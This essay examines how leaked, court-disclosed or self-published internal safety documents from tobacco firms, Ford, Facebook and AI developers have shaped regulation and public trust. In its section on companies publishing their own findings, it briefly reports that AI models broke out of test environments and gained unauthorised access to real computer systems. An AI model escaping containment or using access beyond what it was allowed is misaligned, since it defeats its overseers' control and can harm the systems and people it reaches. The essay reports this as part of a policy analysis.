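# What leaked internal safety documents do to technology policy and public trust

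## How internal safety findings become public

Some of what companies learn from product tests, customer surveys and accident records concerns harm. An internal safety document is a company's own study, memo, test result or policy about harm that its product causes or may cause. Most of these documents stay private, but a few become public, sometimes decades after they were written. Over the past fifty years, they have come from cigarette makers, a car company, a breast implant manufacturer, opioid producers, social media platforms and, most recently, AI developers.

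People who have studied or lived through these leaks disagree about what they accomplish. Some credit disclosure with forcing regulation that governments had put off for years. Others see panic, in the form of public alarm or rules that go beyond the evidence or address the wrong problem. Some worry that companies respond with secrecy by studying less, writing less down, restricting access to what they have, or punishing staff who share it. Many, including at least one famous leaker, have concluded that very little changes. More than one of these views can be right about the same leak, which can lead to a sensible law in one country and the closure of a research team at the company it came from.

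### Five routes, and the people who take them

In a leak, an insider releases internal material without the company's permission. In a public resignation, an employee leaves and announces why, usually without releasing documents. Court disclosure happens when a lawsuit, settlement or judge requires a company to release material. Accidental exposure results from a mistake, such as a misconfigured server or a botched redaction. A company may also publish its own findings.

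The term "whistleblower" does not correspond to any one of these routes. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a legislator or the public. Many researchers use the wider definition in Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which covers current and former members of an organisation and complaints to anyone inside or outside it who may be able to act. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses a separate term, "internal reporting", for complaints to a colleague or manager, and adds that people tend to go outside after their organisation has punished or discouraged such complaints. The narrower definition is more useful for studying how disclosure affects public policy. Someone who leaks a product plan to a gadget website is not a whistleblower, and a whistleblower may testify from memory without leaking anything. Frances Haugen,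 the Facebook product manager who gave internal documents to the press, Congress and the US financial regulator in 2021, was both a leaker and a whistleblower.

Near and Miceli divide the reporting of wrongdoing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, then whether to punish the person who reported it. If an internal report fails, the observer can report to an outside audience and the cycle begins again. Near and Miceli also cite a 1981 survey that asked US federal employees which two things would most encourage them to report. About 80% of respondents chose the prospect of achieving something, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. This suggests that people who go public mostly want a result, which probably affects which documents they leak and when.

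### Why the route matters

The routes differ in who selects the documents, in how much context comes with them, and in whether the company can answer.

When documents are leaked, an insider chooses which ones the public sees. In May 1994, a box of 4,000 pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), as University of California Press' *The Cigarette Papers* recounts. By comparison, the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents*, an archive of the whole industry's papers, now holds 14 million documents, most of them from litigation. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the Brown & Williamson material in a medical journal. The title is apt because leaked documents may be accurate, but outsiders can't tell whether a damning memo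 reflected company policy or one scientist's passing view.

A public resignation gives outsiders a judgement but usually no study to check it against. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on the platform X that the company and its rival OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). A resignation can also prompt colleagues to speak publicly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct.

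Court disclosure works through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand relevant documents to the other. The plaintiff's lawyers then choose which documents to read aloud, and they pick those that help their case. At Minnesota's tobacco trial, the state's lead attorney cross-examined a Brown & Williamson scientist about internal papers, and during a break the defence lawyer David Bernick complained that the documents had been taken out of context, the Minnesota Daily reported. Bernick could still put other papers and witnesses before the same court, a remedy that companies lack after a leak. The 1998 settlement also obliged the companies to place millions of documents in two public depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. After that, anyone who suspected a misleading quotation could read the file around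 it.

When documents come out by accident, it looks as though nobody chose what to release, and sometimes nobody did. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft announcement of an unreleased model in a public data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Quartz reported that the company blamed "human error" in setting up an outside tool. In October 2024, fourteen state attorneys general sued TikTok after investigating the video app for over two years under confidentiality agreements. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that Kentucky's office redacted the confidential passages of its complaint so poorly that a radio station could recover about 30 pages by copying and pasting the text. One passage said that when TikTok tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes, daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The company measured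 the tool's success by whether press coverage improved public trust.

A judge then sealed the whole complaint at Kentucky's request. TikTok's spokesman called the quotations cherry-picked and the documents outdated. Although the exposure was accidental, state lawyers had picked and summarised those passages to win a lawsuit. The full studies remained confidential, so readers could not check either side's claims.

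A company that publishes its own safety findings chooses which to release, when to release them and how to explain them. It can add context, but it can also leave out the worst result without anyone noticing. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune notes that sceptics have seen AI companies' warnings about their own technology as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. So when a company discloses a danger, people may suspect it both of understating the danger and of using it as advertising, sometimes over the same announcement.

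### What a court cannot obtain

Legal privilege leaves a large gap in court disclosure because it lets a company keep communications with its lawyers out of court. For American companies, its modern form comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The facts of that case apply easily to product safety, although the case had nothing to do with it.

In January 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid government officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other employees. That March the company voluntarily reported certain payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and gave a copy of the report to the tax authority. The tax authority immediately began investigating and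 in November demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, which Upjohn refused to hand over.

An appeals court sided largely with the government. It said the privilege covered only the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice, because anything broader would tempt executives to ignore unpleasant facts and would create a "zone of silence" around the company. The Supreme Court reversed. The justices reasoned that lower-level employees often hold the information a lawyer needs, and that without protection companies would investigate themselves less deeply and less well. In response to the worry about silence, they said the privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. The government could not have the questionnaires, but it could question the employees, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them.

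The law firm McGuireWoods still describes *Upjohn* as the widely accepted standard for companies' attorney-client privilege (*Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray*, 2025). According to another firm, Miller & Chevalier (2021), the main limits are that information from elsewhere does not become privileged just because someone mentions it to a lawyer, and that the privilege does not cover communications a client makes to further illegal activity.

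For safety research, this means that a company can keep private a lawyer's memo on what a crash test implies for its liability, but not the result of the test. However, an injured customer cannot easily ask about a study without knowing it exists, whereas the tax authority knew whom to interview because Upjohn had supplied a list. This gives companies a reason to run sensitive research through their legal departments. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how far the industry's lawyers took part in choosing research projects.

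### The cases

Six episodes, or clusters of them, supply most of the evidence.

| Case | Date | Route | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | 1977 | Company memo to a regulator, printed by a magazine | Costs and benefits of preventing fuel-leak fires |
| Breast implants | 1991 | Court disclosure | A manufacturer's memos on testing and on leaking silicone gel |
| Tobacco | 1994 | Leak, then court disclosure from 1998 | Research on nicotine addiction and the health effects of smoking |
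| Opioids | 2016 onward | Court disclosure | Marketing plans and sales records for prescription painkillers |
| Facebook | 2021 | Leak | Research on Instagram's teenage users and on what the news feed promotes |
| AI companies | 2023 to 2026 | Resignations, leaks, accidental exposure, own publication | Warnings from departing staff, draft announcements, reports of models escaping tests |

Real cases don't always fit one category. The tobacco researchers of 1995 worked from an anonymous source's papers, documents that Congress held and a former executive's private files. The Pinto memo hardly fits any category, because Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit analysis* describes it as a memo that Ford sent to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. A document that a company writes to persuade a regulator is different evidence from one that it hoped nobody would see.

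### Judging what followed

Policy is proportionate when its rules target the harm the evidence shows and impose a burden that fits the size and certainty of that harm. Four tests help distinguish proportionate policy from panic, secrecy and noise.

Legislators often respond to a documented harm with a rule that does not address it. *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland's study of American policy after catastrophes, gives the example of a 1993 act that Congress passed in direct response to flooding in the Midwest. Experts had lobbied for money to reduce damage before disasters struck, but the act still released funds only after a disaster.

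An internal document can be genuine and reflect badly on a company without supporting the claims people base on it. *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) reported that Ford had put off cheap improvements to the Pinto for eight years because its cost-benefit analysis showed no profit in acting sooner. But the heading on the figures printed with the article refers to fuel leakage in a rollover test, and the calculations cover 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, while the magazine itself put the number of Pintos on the road at a little over two million.

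One test of a rule is whether it held up under later evidence. This test unavoidably involves some hindsight, so it needs care. Regulators can act reasonably on an incomplete record and still turn out to be wrong, which is a different failing from ignoring what they could have known. The test is harshest on the breast implant case.

**Did the company go on studying the risk?** This is the hardest of the four to apply, because research a company never commissions leaves no record. The available signs are indirect, such as a disbanded team, new limits on who may open a file, or lawyers reviewing the wording of scientific conclusions.

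A rule that meets the first three tests counts as proportionate. A response counts as panic if the public or the legislature misread the documents, or if the rule addressed something other than the documented harm or went well beyond what the evidence could support at the time. An outcome counts as secretive if the company stopped looking for harms or stopped writing down what it found, regardless of what the legislature did, so one disclosure can receive two verdicts.

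A negligible outcome is easy to recognise if no rule follows, but less obvious when a statute exists and conduct stays the same. Birkland found that the idea of reducing disaster damage in advance had entered federal law repeatedly, yet between 1988 and mid-1996 spending under the main programme was less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief. Counting laws would have overstated how much was being done to reduce damage.

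### Why sequence is not cause

If a legislature passes a law a few months after a newspaper prints internal documents, the timing doesn't by itself show that the leak led to the law. Campaigners, journalists and leakers all have reasons to say it did.

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in connection with disasters. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* reviews the idea of a focusing event, a sudden, rare and harmful occurrence that exposes a policy failure and can open a "window of opportunity" for change. The idea derives from the political scientist John Kingdon, who described problems, proposals and politics as separate streams that occasionally meet. In his account, the proposal is often older than the event. A leak may therefore revive an existing bill, which is a real effect but a smaller one than prompting someone to write it.

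When a lawsuit closely follows a leak, the dates can wrongly suggest that the leak caused it, as happened with tobacco. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) reports that by 17 May 1994 the Brown & Williamson papers had been reaching journalists and anti-smoking members of Congress for a few weeks. On 23 May, Mississippi became the first state to sue the industry for the cost of treating smokers, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail*. Lawyers do not put together a suit of that size in a few weeks, so the papers are unlikely to have started it, though they may well have strengthened it later as evidence.

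Disclosure and regulation can also have a common cause. Deaths lead to lawsuits, which bring out documents, and the same deaths lead voters to demand laws. The laws would then follow the documents even if no legislator had read them. Leakers' motives add a subtler bias. If insiders come forward when they expect to achieve something, as the federal survey suggests, they will tend to do so when legislators are already listening. Leaks and laws would then occur close together even if leaks had no effect.

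There is better evidence than timing for whether a leak influenced policy, though it takes work to find. Drafters may cite the leaked documents, or a bill's text may change after the leak in a way that matches what the documents revealed. It also helps to look at a comparable country or industry that had no leak, since the leak is more likely to have mattered if that country or industry failed to act than if it acted just as quickly.

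AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, a case study by an organisation that supports whistleblowers, credits her disclosures about Facebook with contributing to the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. It also quotes a report that in late 2021 she was advising lawmakers who were "putting the final touches" on new rules. Both statements can be true. Lawmakers must have been working on the rules before the leak, which came only a few weeks earlier, but she may still have changed clauses or votes.

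## The view that leaks force overdue regulation: the tobacco papers

Frances Haugen argued before the US Senate in October 2021 that nobody outside Facebook could properly judge its choices, because "only Facebook gets to look under the hood". In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she cited tobacco as a precedent, saying that the government acted once people realised the cigarette companies were hiding harm. Stanton Glantz, the professor who had received the Brown & Williamson papers, watched the whole hearing and wrote in *Facebook IS like Big Tobacco* (2021) that, after 27 years of research on the tobacco industry's documents, he thought the comparison was right.

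On this view, a regulator needs evidence to write a rule and usually has to defend the rule in court. If the best evidence sits in the files of a company that denies the harm, the regulator can either wait or act on weaker evidence and risk losing. An insider who releases the files supplies the missing evidence. The regulation that follows is overdue because the harm justified it long before anyone outside the company could prove it. AIWI reasons similarly when it credits Haugen's disclosures with contributing to European and British law. University of California Press goes furthest. In its description of *The Cigarette Papers*, by Glantz and his colleagues, it calls the revelations "what started it all", meaning the lawsuits, the settlement talks and the fights over cigarette taxes.

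Tobacco is the best case for this view. It is also unusually well documented, so researchers can check which papers reached whom and when.

### How the papers got out

In 1988, the Louisville law firm Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs hired Merrell Williams at $9 an hour. He had a doctorate in theatre and had been selling cars and tending bar. The firm was defending Brown & Williamson against smokers' lawsuits and wanted someone to pick out the records that could hurt the company in court, as Cummings and Pollay explain in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*. The 4,000 pages that later became famous were far from a random sample, because Williams chose them from material that he and his colleagues had been paid to search for damaging documents.

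Williams carried papers out under his clothes for about four years, until the law firm laid him off in 1992. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013), he then failed to interest an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor. In 1993, after heart surgery that he blamed on smoking and job stress, he had a lawyer approach the tobacco company with a demand for $2.5 million. The company and the law firm went to court instead. A judge ordered him to return the papers and forbade him to discuss them, even with his own lawyer. He returned two boxes but had kept copies.

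The papers finally reached Congress after Williams met Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had made a fortune suing asbestos companies. Scruggs and the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, flew the papers to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman, the congressman whose subcommittee had just heard tobacco executives deny under oath that nicotine was addictive. Scruggs also bought Williams a house and a sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year. This arrangement gave Brown & Williamson's lawyers much to question, but it did not affect whether the papers were genuine.

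Glantz's box of tobacco papers arrived on 12 May 1994 with a return address of "Mr Butts", a talking cigarette in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. Glantz (1996), in *Stubbing out the truth*, recalls that so many reporters and lawyers came to copy the papers that he gave them to the university library. Brown & Williamson did not learn where they were until January 1995, when a lawyer suing the company told a judge that papers in a public library could hardly be secret. The company demanded the papers back, along with the names of everyone who had read them, and sent private investigators to watch the reading room. When the university refused, the company sued.

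By then the library was preparing to put scans on a disc and on the web, mainly to shorten the queue. Jon Wiener's 1996 article in The Nation describes how much that helped. The university's lawyer argued that Brown & Williamson still had its originals and so had lost no property. The company wanted a court order to stop publication, which American judges rarely grant. It lost in San Francisco on 25 May 1995 and in two higher courts in June, according to *Background on the Documents that Appear on this Web Site*. The library began posting the papers within a day of the last ruling. In five weeks readers requested more than 52,000 documents.

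### What the papers showed

On 19 July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) gave almost a whole issue to five articles by Glantz and his colleagues. Glantz told Wiener that the editors had sent the articles to eight reviewers instead of the usual three.

*Nicotine and addiction* (1995) covers research and comment inside Brown & Williamson and its British parent from 1962 to 1984. Throughout that period, staff treated nicotine as the drug that explained why people smoked, and in the early years executives explicitly called it addictive. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The paper also found little internal research on nicotine's taste, although the industry was telling regulators that smokers wanted nicotine for its sensory qualities.

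The papers' evidence on disease was damaging but less quotable. According to the Los Angeles Times at the time of the leak, one company scientist reported in 1965 that animal tests had found smoke "weakly carcinogenic". The Yeaman memo also proposed that the industry admit a possible link with cancer so that it could work openly on removing the cause. Brown & Williamson responded in May 1994 by releasing other studies that it said showed nicotine was not addictive. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* makes a good argument against the idea that the company was honestly unconvinced, since an unconvinced company would have had no reason to let lawyers steer its scientists away from certain research.

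Very little of this was new information about cigarettes themselves. The US Surgeon General had tied smoking to lung cancer in 1964 and had called nicotine addictive in the 1980s. Outsiders learned that a manufacturer had privately reached similar conclusions, in the case of addiction some two decades earlier, and had gone on denying them. Doctors already knew about the harm but lacked proof of what the companies knew and intended, whereas Haugen's version of the argument assumes that only the company knows about the harm.

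### The regulator's missing evidence

That piece had a specific legal use. Since 1938, American law has defined drugs to include any article, other than food, that is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Published science could show that nicotine affected the body, but it was harder to show that manufacturers intended this effect, because they sold cigarettes as a pleasure and made no medical claims for them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had therefore not regulated ordinary cigarettes.

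In August 1996 the FDA reversed its position. Its *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996) cites two kinds of evidence that had appeared since 1980, the scientific consensus on addiction and the disclosure of thousands of pages of internal company documents about what manufacturers intended. Regulators rarely state so plainly that internal papers changed their position, and this is the strongest single piece of evidence for the view that leaks force overdue regulation.

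The tobacco case is still weaker evidence for this view than it looks. The FDA set out three grounds for finding intent and said that each was sufficient alone. The first was that any reasonable manufacturer could foresee that customers would become addicted. The second was that customers did smoke mainly for the drug, with studies putting 77% to 92% of smokers as addicted. The third was that the manufacturers' own statements and research showed their intent. Only the third ground needed internal papers, and many of those came from Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, whose files Williams had never seen. The Department of Justice's later appeal, *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, traces the new material to the FDA's own investigation, congressional hearings, and disclosures by company officials and employees. It also notes that the investigation began with petitions from public health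 groups.

The FDA proposed its rule on 11 August 1995, 23 days after the JAMA issue. That is far too short a time to write such a rule, but the articles could still have influenced the decision to publish it, since a proposal like this needed political backing. Cummings and Pollay report that President Clinton later said the published summaries of the documents had influenced his decision to go ahead.

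The rule was aimed at children. It banned sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the identification of customers under 27, and confined vending machines and self-service displays to adult-only premises. Most advertising had to be black text on white, and brand names were banned from T-shirts and sports sponsorship. The FDA considered banning sales to adults but decided against it, fearing that sudden withdrawal would endanger millions of addicted people, overwhelm doctors and create a black market in worse cigarettes.

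Tobacco companies, advertisers and retailers sued. For their main motion, they accepted the FDA's findings about addiction and intent as true, so the courts never had to decide whether the agency had read the documents correctly. The trial judge upheld the FDA's authority but struck down the advertising limits. The Federalist Society's *Tobacco-Free FDA*, a critical account, stresses that he had to go through internal memoranda to find intent, and that he conceded no court had ever found intent without some claim by the manufacturer. An appeals court threw out the whole rule in August 1998, and the Supreme Court agreed on 21 March 2000 (Tobacco Control Laws, *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, 2000). The justices reasoned that the drug laws would require a ban on a product this dangerous, and that Congress could not have intended such a ban.

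The leak worked roughly as admirers of leaks say they do. It gave a regulator evidence it had lacked, and the regulator acted within about two years. But the rule failed because of a problem that no internal memo could have fixed.

### What the other 35 million pages did

Much of what people now attribute to "the tobacco papers" came out through the courts. Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross sued in 1994, claiming that the tobacco companies had defrauded the public about smoking and should repay the cost of treating smokers. Roberta Walburn, one of the lawyers who brought the case, recalls in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (1999) that many plaintiffs' lawyers thought the leaked papers had made further searching unnecessary. But her team guessed that the companies or their lawyers still had the best material, and spent four years getting hold of it.

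Minnesota obtained about 35 million pages of internal documents, or some 9,000 pages for every page in the leaked set. Earlier plaintiffs had obtained almost none from the 1950s to the 1970s, and about 1.7 million pages in the 1980s. The companies contested nearly every request, and the dispute went twice to the US Supreme Court. Minnesota needed sixteen months and eight trial court orders just to get the indexes that the companies' lawyers had made of company files. Near the end of the trial, the companies also had to give up about 40,000 documents that they had claimed were privileged. Judges found that many contained science rather than legal advice, or that privilege did not apply because the communications furthered a crime or fraud.

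The Minnesota documents were more numerous than the leaked papers and covered more of the industry. The leaked papers came from one company group, so the rest of the industry could treat them as Brown & Williamson's embarrassment. Minnesota's came from seven manufacturers and two industry bodies, according to *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (Hirschhorn, 2002), a manual for researchers printed by the World Health Organization (WHO). They included a 1958 report by three British scientists who had visited almost every American tobacco company and found that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. They also included a 1969 note, written 25 years before the leak, in which the Philip Morris scientist William Dunn linked disclosure to regulation. He agreed that cigarette smoke was a drug but warned of "dangerous FDA implications" if the idea got out.

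The state put only about 2,000 documents before the jury and settled in May 1998, before a verdict. MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008) reports that the companies gave a different explanation for settling, saying they could not get a fair trial under Minnesota's consumer laws and an allegedly biased judge. Both sides had reasons to favor their own account. But Walburn's team had copied the most useful 1% to 2% of the collection, and lawyers for the other states were soon working from that set.

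In November 1998, 46 states signed a national settlement worth $206 billion. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. The national agreement banned cartoons and billboards in cigarette advertising, restricted branded merchandise, paid for a national anti-smoking campaign and made the companies put their documents online. Individuals kept the right to sue. An earlier proposal, from June 1997, would have given the industry much more protection, but it needed an act of Congress and stalled there. When a Minnesota court ordered the release of privileged papers in March 1998, the state's attorney general predicted that they would sink any settlement that shielded the companies from class actions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Orders Release of Industry Documents*. The proposal did fail, but it is difficult to say how much the papers contributed, since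 the bill had other opponents.

Researchers kept finding evidence in the archive after the companies had agreed to pay. The WHO's *Tobacco Industry Documents* reports that by 2008 the archive held 43 million pages and researchers had published nearly 500 papers from it. Some of their findings were directly useful to legislators. In a 1987 paper, for instance, a Philip Morris analyst calculated that tax-driven price rises in 1982 and 1983 had led two million adults to quit and kept 600,000 teenagers from starting. Health officials had long argued that taxes reduce smoking, and it helped their case to have figures the industry had produced for its own planning. Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues, who reviewed the archive's history and uses, write that few single events have had so dramatic an effect on tobacco control as the documents' release.

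### Fifteen years to a statute

After the Supreme Court's ruling in 2000, only Congress could give the FDA power over cigarettes. Clinton asked for a law the same day, and members of both parties proposed one, but the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, said he did not think FDA regulation was needed, CancerNetwork reported. Congress did not pass a law until 2009.

The Justice Department sued the companies under the federal racketeering law in 1999, as The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* notes. It won in August 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main cigarette makers had misled the public for years about the dangers of smoking. She ordered them to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". The judgment also extended until 2021 the companies' duty to publish documents from smoking lawsuits, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

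President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009, fifteen years and about six weeks after the first newspaper reports of the Williams papers in early May 1994. The Act gave the FDA authority over tobacco products, required the agency to reissue most of its 1996 rule, and barred it from banning cigarettes outright.

The text of the Act is better evidence of the documents' influence than its date. Its opening findings cite the 2006 judgment on marketing to young people and on the companies' control of nicotine doses. It also prohibits describing cigarettes as "light", "mild" or "low" unless the FDA has approved it. Researchers using the court-released archive had shown that the companies knew for decades that smokers of "light" cigarettes took bigger puffs or smoked more to get the same nicotine, yet still sold the products as reassurance. The documents'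 influence on these provisions is fairly clear, but it came through discovery, a trial and a judge's findings, with only a small contribution from Williams's box.

The gap also had several causes. The FDA took fifteen months from the leak to propose a rule and another year to finish it. Litigation took the next three and a half years, and Congress took nine more. By 2000 nobody in Washington could plausibly say that the evidence was missing, yet more than half of the delay was still to come. Haugen's remark that the government took action is true, but it omits how long that took. In the week she testified, *Fortune* (2021) similarly used the tobacco fight as a hint of how long Congress might take to act on Facebook.

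### Would it have happened anyway?

Sceptics can point out that the legal campaign against the industry was already under way before the leak. In *Cornered* (1998), the journalist Peter Pringle dates what he calls the "Third Wave" of tobacco litigation from 1993, the year before the leak. A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books argued that the tobacco bill then before Congress made sense only as a product of the power of trial lawyers, and named Scruggs as its real originator. The papers' release partly supports this, because the men who flew them to Washington sued the industry on Mississippi's behalf later that month. On that reading, the leak was part of a lawsuit they had already planned.

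Adult smoking was also falling before the leak, from about 42% in 1965 to 25% in 1994, according to federal health surveys. It fell more slowly per year afterwards, reaching about 21% in 2009, although Moore in 2013 credited the documents with "dramatic declines in smoking". His claim fits teenagers better. Smoking among high school students was rising in the mid-1990s, peaked at about 36% in 1997 and had dropped to about 20% by 2009. That decline began three years after the leak and coincided with the settlements, higher cigarette prices and new advertising limits, all of which the documents contributed to.

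Starting a lawsuit did not mean winning it, and Walburn says that when Minnesota sued, the tobacco companies had never lost a case. Their lawyers had argued that the science was unsettled and that smokers had made a free choice. Both arguments depended on keeping the companies' own views private. In 1980, someone at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, wrote that addiction was the most potent weapon a lawyer could have in a lung cancer case, because an addicted smoker has not chosen freely. In August 1996, a Florida jury awarded a smoker $750,000 against Brown & Williamson. Glantz says the papers played a key role in the verdict.

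The leak also made it easier for later lawyers to request more documents, and Cummings and Pollay credit the JAMA articles and the book with helping to find them. Minnesota's lawyers, however, already had the 1.7 million pages from the 1980s to guide them, and might well have demanded everything without Williams's leak. They also had to ignore colleagues who thought his 4,000 pages were enough. The leak probably brought the FDA's rule forward and strengthened the early suits, but the case that it produced the 1998 settlements or the 2009 Act is much weaker.

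### Were the rules proportionate?

The rules do well by the tests set out earlier. The leaked documents supported the main claims that people based on them, and the much larger archive, whose contents the companies could not choose, confirmed what the leaked sample had suggested. Later evidence has not overturned the findings on addiction or disease. In 1994 it was reasonable to worry, as with any leak, that outsiders were mistaking one scientist's stray remark for company policy, but by 1998 there was little reason to. The tobacco case is less useful for judging whether disclosure discourages research, because lawyers already controlled much of the industry's science decades before Williams took his job.

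The 1996 rule fit the harm described in the leaked papers well but not perfectly. The papers were mostly about addiction and disease in adults, whereas the rule dealt with sales and advertising to children. The FDA justified this focus with evidence that nearly all smokers start before leaving high school, and company marketing plans aimed at teenagers supported its case. The rule's burden was also modest for a product that the agency linked to more than 400,000 American deaths a year. Adults could still buy cigarettes, as they can under the 2009 Act.

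The record on speed is much worse, since most of the 1996 rule came back into force only in June 2010, almost fourteen years after the FDA first issued it. The agency had estimated that about a million children and adolescents were taking up smoking each year, and that a third of those who became regular smokers would die early from it. In the meantime, the 1998 settlement had removed the billboards and cartoons, but it gave regulators no power over what went into a cigarette.

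## The view that leaks set off panic: the Pinto memo, breast implants and the Instagram slides

The tobacco papers held up because they matched a much larger archive that nobody had picked for effect. Few leaked documents can be checked this way, and people who associate leaks with panic start from that problem. Whoever picks the pages has thousands to choose from and space for one or two, so they tend to pick the most shocking, whether or not it is typical. Readers see that page without the study's method or the explanation its writers gave in a meeting. The company could supply the context, but the leak has given people a reason to disbelieve it. Legislators then respond to the headline. The rules they write may cost a lot and protect few people, and they are hard to undo, because voters will blame the next injury on an official who relaxes a rule but rarely notice one who leaves it alone.

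### How repetition makes a risk seem bigger

Kuran and Sunstein (1999) described a mechanism for this kind of alarm in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who has just read about a burning car will probably overestimate the odds of a car fire.

Two social processes then build on the habit. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and each person who joins makes the belief look better supported. In a reputational cascade, people hide their doubts or repeat the common view because they want approval. The two processes reinforce each other. As people talk more about a danger, they recall examples more easily, think it more likely, and talk about it more. The risk can come to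 seem more probable, and belief in it more widespread, without anyone having learned anything new about it.

Joining in can be reasonable, because most people can't test a fuel tank or read an epidemiological study and so take cues from others. Kuran and Sunstein note that people with good private information may not be swayed. After a leak, though, many of the best-informed people work for the accused company, so their doubts about the danger carry little weight.

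Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately set off cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They find such people on every side, including at corporations that publicise exceptionally large jury awards to win limits on lawsuits. But a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein concede that these campaigns often do good by getting a neglected problem discussed, and cite the campaign against smoking as an example.

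### What the Pinto memo calculated

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, in September 1970. Three years later, two employees wrote "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires", which Ford submitted to NHTSA, the road safety agency, to argue against stricter fuel-leak rules. The paper's calculation, which survives in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), compares one year's costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks in rollovers.

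| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.50 million |

The cost is almost 2.8 times the benefit. On these numbers, the change would have been worth making only if it cost less than about $4 a vehicle.

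The $200,000 figure that people remember with disgust came from the government. NHTSA had estimated in 1972 that a road death cost society $200,725. *1978* (2006), a chapter on the Pinto in an engineering ethics textbook, gives the breakdown, which includes $173,300 for lost future productivity, $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering, and $900 for the funeral. A reader may well object to valuing a life mainly by its output, but the objection applies to the regulator's method as much as to Ford's.

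Ford's other inputs were more questionable. Mother Jones pointed out that the memo assumed one serious burn injury for each death, whereas a burn specialist put the ratio at ten to one. That change alone, from 180 injuries to 1,800, raises the injury line to $120.6 million and the total benefit to about $158 million, which exceeds the cost. The magazine also complained that a rubber bladder inside the tank would cost $5.08 instead of $11, but the lower price does not reverse the result by itself. Twelve and a half million bladders would cost $63.5 million, still more than Ford's original estimate of the benefit. The tests that the magazine cited for the bladder also involved rear-end crashes, not rollovers.

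NHTSA therefore had good reason to distrust the paper. But Ford's analysts were estimating costs and benefits to the whole country, for vehicles from every manufacturer, not calculating whether Ford would save money by letting Pinto owners burn and paying their families.

### How the memo became a story about one car

In August 1977 Mother Jones used the memo's calculation to explain why Ford had kept selling an unsafe Pinto, and that is roughly how the public came to understand it. The magazine told readers that the $11 change would have helped in rear-end collisions as well as rollovers. The dates don't fit that account very well. The Pinto's tank was in production three years before the memo, so the memo cannot explain the original design, although it might still reveal something about Ford's attitude afterwards.

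Retellings made the error worse. *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*, by the Center for Auto Safety, whose files the magazine had used, describes a study suggesting that it would be cheaper for Ford to pay for deaths than to change the tank. A teaching case from the Australian business school AGSM sets out the arithmetic and concludes that Ford decided on that basis not to modify the car. *The high cost of deregulation* turns the 12.5 million vehicles into 12.5 million Pintos. The popular reference page *True Conspiracy the Ford Pinto Memorandum* has 11 million Pintos and presents NHTSA's cost of a death as the expected price of an out-of-court settlement. Ford built about 3.15 million Pintos in total. Anyone could have noticed the inflated counts, but copying a striking number is easier than checking it, as Kuran and Sunstein's account would predict.

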